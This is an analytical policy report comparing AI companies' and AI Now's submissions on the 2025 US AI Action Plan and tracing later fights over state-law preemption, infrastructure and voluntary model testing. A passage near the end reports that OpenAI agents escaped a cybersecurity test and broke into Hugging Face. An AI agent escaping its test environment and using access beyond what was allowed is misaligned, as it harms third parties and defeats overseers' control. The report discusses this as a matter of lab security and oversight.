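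Google's liability proposal is the part of its filing that would most directly affect people harmed by AI. Under it, whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system would be responsible for that step. Google expected much of the responsibility to fall on deployers, the businesses that put a model into a product or service, because they know how people use it. Developers would give deployers the information they needed to follow the law, but would not be responsible when customers or users misused a model.

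Platformer objected that Google would escape responsibility even if someone used its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google's principle seems to support part of this objection. A developer decides how to train a model and which requests the model should refuse, so the developer has the most control over how adequate those safeguards are. A rule based on control could hold the developer liable for weak safeguards and the user liable for the attack.

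Google also opposed disclosure laws that would expose trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections. It preferred the reports that developers already publish about their models. Anthropic wanted the government to encourage companies to disclose more about their testing and security under a common standard, but did not ask for a law requiring it.

Google wanted the Commerce Department to develop voluntary AI evaluations, especially for weapons and cyberattacks, where the government has expertise that companies lack. It hoped other countries would accept the results, so that a developer tested by its home government would not have to be tested again in every market.

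Google described energy supply as the main short-term limit on AI infrastructure. It cited a forecast that AI data centres' power demand would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asked for faster permits, better links between regional grids and government help to reduce the risk of investing in new energy technology. It also wanted the federal government to sustain its research funding, to give scientists computing power, data and advanced models, to offer prizes for solving important problems and to support partnerships with the national laboratories.

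Google, which sells cloud services, asked agencies to buy from several suppliers whose products work together. It suggested measures against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" in government technology. AI Now had made a similar request to the FTC, aimed at Google among other companies.

### Where the three filings conflict

The companies disagreed most sharply over chip sales to countries other than China. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on middle-tier countries, while OpenAI wanted fewer countries in that tier and no caps on computing power. Google thought the diffusion rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies, a position that matched its interest in selling cloud services abroad. It promised a fuller response by 15 May. The Center for AI Safety cited a New York Times report that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, but the two companies' filings still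 differed.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on China itself were closer than their wording implies. OpenAI suggested a control on chips for running models, which would probably have covered the H20 because it is well suited to that use.

All three companies wanted federal experts able to evaluate advanced models. Anthropic was the only one to accept that testing might have to become compulsory. OpenAI alone made testing part of a proposed deal on state law. The Center for AI Safety cautioned that the filings were political documents written for the Trump administration and might not fully represent the companies' views.

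| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preemption of state rules on the security of advanced models, for companies that join a voluntary federal programme | No position | Preemption of state laws affecting advanced models |
| Copyright | Protect fair use for training; weigh in on court cases; resist foreign restrictions | No position in its own filing | Keep fair use and exceptions for mining text and data |
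| Export controls | More countries in the top tier; no country caps; possible wider controls on China | Restrict the H20; lower the licence-free threshold; spend more on enforcement | Ease burdens on US cloud companies; simplify licensing; fund enforcement |
| Government testing | Voluntary, with liability protection in return | Build federal capacity now; require testing if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary, with results that other countries accept |
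| Public support for infrastructure | Tax credits, loans, purchase commitments, faster permits and a transmission law | 50 gigawatts by 2027 through faster permits, federal land and existing funds | Faster permits, grid improvements and help with investment risk |

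## Where they disagree, and what the government did

The AI Action Plan gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much of what all three had asked for, and gave AI Now very little. The companies got less of what they wanted where they had disagreed with each other or where the government needed Congress to act.

### The plan of July 2025

The White House's plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies. Three of President Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios on science, David Sacks on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio on national security. The White House released three executive orders with the plan, on data centre permits, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. The IAPP pointed out that the orders, unlike the plan, bind agencies.

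The plan matches the companies' filings most closely on construction. All three companies had asked for faster permits, and the plan recommends new exemptions from environmental review for data centres, a wider fast-track process and, as Anthropic had suggested, the use of federal land. The companies also wanted more AI in government. Under the plan, agencies would provide advanced language models to every employee whose work could benefit from them. A shared purchasing system would let agencies choose among several models, which is close to what Google requested.

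The plan also reflects several of Anthropic's proposals on security. The government kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would test advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan calls for more classified computing facilities and for security standards for the most sensitive data centres.

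The plan offers something to each side of the companies' argument over chips. According to AGORA's online copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government would help American companies sell packages of chips, models and software to allies, which suited OpenAI and Google. It would also explore location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling, and develop new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. Anthropic had wanted the government to restrict the H20 and lower the number of chips that foreign buyers could order without a licence, but the plan does neither.

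The plan omits several other requests. It contains no sovereign wealth fund, transmission law or tax credits for data centres, all of which OpenAI had proposed, and no target of 50 gigawatts. It leaves out Google's proposed rules on liability and does not ask Congress to preempt state laws. It also does not address copyright, though President Trump took the companies' side in his speech at the launch. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues reported in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that Trump said AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book, and that China was not doing so.

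The plan includes a few of AI Now's concerns. Agencies would study how AI affects jobs and warn operators of critical infrastructure about attacks such as data poisoning, which Brennan and colleagues had also raised. But the plan sets no limits on the most harmful uses of AI, does not require independent testing before release, gives communities no power to refuse a data centre, and does not mention unions.

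The plan goes directly against AI Now's advice in two places. It says the FTC investigations begun under President Biden should be reviewed, and that the FTC should seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also supports the National AI Research Resource and calls for leading technology companies to supply it with computing power and models. AI Now had warned OSTP in 2021 that the resource would depend on these companies.

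### A Silicon Valley wish list?

Myers West told Defense One that the plan reads "just like a wish list from Silicon Valley", according to the AI Now Institute's *How the White House AI plan helps and hurts in the race*. In another interview, which the AI Now Institute also republished, she said tech billionaires had written the plan for themselves. The day before the plan's release, she and Kak had already called it the work of "Big Tech interests" in the AI Now Institute's coalition announcement. The charge therefore began as a prediction based on the companies' filings, their lobbying and the backgrounds of the officials involved.

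There is some evidence that the industry had access. The campaign group Issue One found that eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying so far in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights amid regulatory rollback*. OpenAI's spending was up 44 per cent on the year before. Sacks co-hosted a podcast with other venture capitalists, whose support was the start of Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley, according to Goldman's *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). The headline of the Associated Press' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as leaning heavily on the industry's ideas. OpenAI's Lehane publicly welcomed the result, as the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM* noted.

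None of this shows that a particular request caused a particular passage. The administration had announced its aims before the companies wrote to it, and the companies wrote their filings to suit those aims, so similar wording would be expected even if nobody at OSTP had read the filings. If a match were enough to show influence, AI Now would deserve credit for the passage on data poisoning.

An unusual phrase shared by a response and the plan is better evidence of influence than a shared goal. Two such phrases appear in the responses that Carvão and colleagues quote. The venture capital firm True Ventures proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", and the plan creates one under almost exactly that name. General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of another venture capital firm, wanted "AI Centers of Excellence", which also appear in the plan. Even these are weak clues, because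 other industries already have information-sharing centres and "centre of excellence" is a stock phrase in government. Early drafts of the plan, or records of who met its authors, would be much better evidence.

Carvão and colleagues at Harvard published their study in June 2025, before the plan came out, so it covers what people asked for but not whether they got it. The 45 responses they read closely came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, three companies outside technology and 11 universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. AI Now was not among them. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to assign every response in the docket up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". They first compared its labels with those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the labels matched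 for about 99 per cent of institution types and about 85 per cent of worldviews.

Their main finding is that companies in the industry had different priorities. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while IBM and Microsoft put more weight on trust and documentation. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Nearly all the large companies wanted more infrastructure, and few companies mentioned discrimination by algorithms. Industry and civil society disagreed most clearly on preemption.

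These labels may be wrong even where the two language models agreed. The researchers told Gemini to count any emphasis on American leadership against foreign rivals as a national security view. OSTP had asked about American leadership, so this instruction probably inflated the category. The researchers also present Anthropic as arguing for binding regulation, which overstates its conditional support for compulsory tests.

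The IAPP compared the organisations' comments with the plan and found that the plan reflected widespread calls for AI education and training, more energy and data centres, and co-operation between government and industry. The plan also attacked "woke AI", which had been a priority for only a few organisations, and went further than most commenters on chip manufacturing, export controls and military AI. It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

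Those results support a narrower version of AI Now's charge. Industry did better than its critics, but the administration added its own priorities and left out some of what the companies most wanted. Some critics of the plan also liked parts of it. In a statement included in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the plan would increase oversight of AI while avoiding firm rules, and welcomed its sections on biosecurity, testing and incident response.

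### Do state laws obstruct AI or fill a gap?

Adam Thierer made the clearest case against AI Now's position on state laws in his filing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that a patchwork of state rules raises costs and discourages new products, and that start-ups suffer most because they cannot afford the lawyers that large companies can. If he is right, the laws AI Now defends would strengthen the firms it wants to weaken. The strongest support he cited came from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who signed a broad AI law in 2024 while warning that such laws could deter competition and asking Congress for a single national approach.

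Thierer also argued that there was little gap to fill, because civil rights law, product recalls, the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and ordinary lawsuits already apply to AI. He wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws or, failing that, to pass a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules at every level of government. As precedents, he cited a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from overregulating commercial human spaceflight.

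The precedents are narrower than the proposal, since one concerned taxes and the other concerned federal rules for a tiny industry. Thierer's filing contains predictions of what state AI laws will cost, but no measurements. Existing law protects people only if somebody enforces it. The FTC enforces the ban on deceptive practices, but the plan calls for it to pull back from cases that burden AI.

AI Now's best evidence is that there is no general federal AI law and that the plan did nothing to create one. States had begun to act on employment, education, health care and policing, the areas the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed in its response to the plan. This shows that federal law leaves room for state protections, but not that the state laws work.

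Just before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. According to the IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the moratorium would have tied states' broadband funding to compliance. The ACLU said that 17 Republican governors had opposed it. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend that moratorium, though some may have preferred a narrower one.

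The plan then tried to influence the states through federal funding. Agencies with discretionary AI-related funding would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and give less where its rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. CFO Dive noted that it defined neither "burdensome" laws nor the funds at stake, which left states to guess at both. Myers West called the plan a "workaround" of the failed moratorium. That describes the aim fairly, although a state could still keep its law and lose the money.

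In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Congress passed no such law, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

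MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the threat influenced Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming onerous state laws. The number of state AI bills nationwide kept rising.

Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, dropped many safety and testing requirements. Supporters of preemption can treat the replacement as an admission that the first law was too burdensome. It also shows that a state can revise its own law without Congress, although a federal lawsuit may have sped up the change.

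In March 2026 the White House set out what it wanted from Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would no longer regulate the development of AI or penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The limit on penalties is close to Google's request on liability. States could still enforce general child-protection laws. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC denied that the agency has that power.

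Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a statute. Their draft of June 2026 would have required developers of the most advanced models to disclose information about those models and report serious safety incidents. In exchange, it would have limited state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need this sort of bipartisan bargain.

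The two members' FRONTIER Act is narrower. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would still let them regulate the businesses and people who use AI. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal rules a minimum. At the end of November Congress had still passed nothing, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

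Better evidence would help settle this disagreement. Researchers could measure what start-ups and large companies each spend to comply with a state law, check whether companies withdraw products from strict states, and compare those states with others on how often people are harmed and obtain a remedy. Court rulings on the executive order would decide only who has the power to regulate.

### Who gains from public support for infrastructure?

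The AI Action Plan accepted part of AI Now's diagnosis. It said that getting computing power on a large scale often requires a long contract with one of the biggest cloud companies, and that most academics and many start-ups cannot afford one. It proposed a financial market in which people could buy computing power for immediate or future use, as they buy commodities. This could make it easier for small buyers to rent chips, but the same few companies would probably own most of them.

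The argument for public benefit is that the country needs more electricity anyway. The plan describes American energy capacity as stagnant since the 1970s, and new power lines and generators can serve homes and factories as well as data centres. AI Now objects to the terms of federal support. The plan makes that support conditional on keeping out technology from China and other adversaries, but not on fair access to the new computing power or lower bills for other customers. For subsidised chip factories, it removes policy requirements that the administration considers "extraneous".

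Thierer, an unlikely ally of AI Now on this point, also wanted those who cause the costs of new grid infrastructure to pay for them. He blamed monopoly utilities for much of the shortage and would rely on competition among energy suppliers to fix it, whereas AI Now wants communities to be able to say no.

The evidence on competition differs between levels of the market. Competition among models is strong. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Customers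 who dislike one developer's prices therefore have alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few firms control the technology.

Computing power looks more concentrated. According to Open Markets' figures from 2025, three companies held two-thirds of the cloud market. A downloaded model still needs chips to run. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison came from Amazon, one of those three companies. The leading closed models also came from companies already on AI Now's June 2025 list of main players.

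AI Now's concern is therefore more convincing about data centres and chips than about models. Testing it would require tracking the largest cloud companies' market share and profit margins as the subsidised projects open, and checking whether new developers can rent computing power without giving a cloud company a stake in their business. Electricity bills near the new data centres would show who is paying.

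Some communities have not waited for such evidence. By August 2026 dozens of local and state governments had adopted or debated a pause on new data centres, according to an article the AI Now Institute lists on its website. In October New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium at an event AI Now co-hosted. AI Now has made more progress on this demand locally than in Washington.

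### Is voluntary testing enough?

The plan left the testing of advanced models to agreements between CAISI and their developers, but it proposed binding rules for buying synthetic DNA. Research institutions that take federal money would have to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It did not explain why a university should face an enforceable duty when an AI company testing for biological weapons risks should not.

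In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported. The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

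AI Now objects that outsiders can't check how the system works. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, argued in August that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the tests because the framework and the government's evaluations are secret. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. The Institute for Law & AI criticised the government's use of such powers from the companies' perspective, objecting that officials were relying on legal authorities never meant for advanced AI, with no due process for the company affected. It wanted Congress to legislate.

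There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be useful to an attacker, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the risks they test for, the standard a model must meet and the number of models that failed.

Supporters of voluntary testing can also point out that it has given officials early access without a new law, and that the government acted when it was worried about Anthropic's models. But the government used a compulsory power to do so, so the episode is poor evidence that voluntary co-operation is enough.

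AI Now's Khlaaf has focused on the companies' own practices. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. She also called it a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products. If she is right about the cause, rules on how developers run their laboratories might have prevented the incident, but testing models before release would not have, because the incident happened during a test.

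The White House Accord on Super Intelligence moves a little in that direction. It is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

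Outside audits partly meet AI Now's demand that companies stop evaluating their own products, but the companies will choose the auditors and can leave the Accord, which is voluntary. Its value will depend on how companies respond when an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a profitable release. Delaying the release and publishing the reason would weaken the case for compulsory testing, while replacing the auditor or keeping the finding private would show that AI Now was right.
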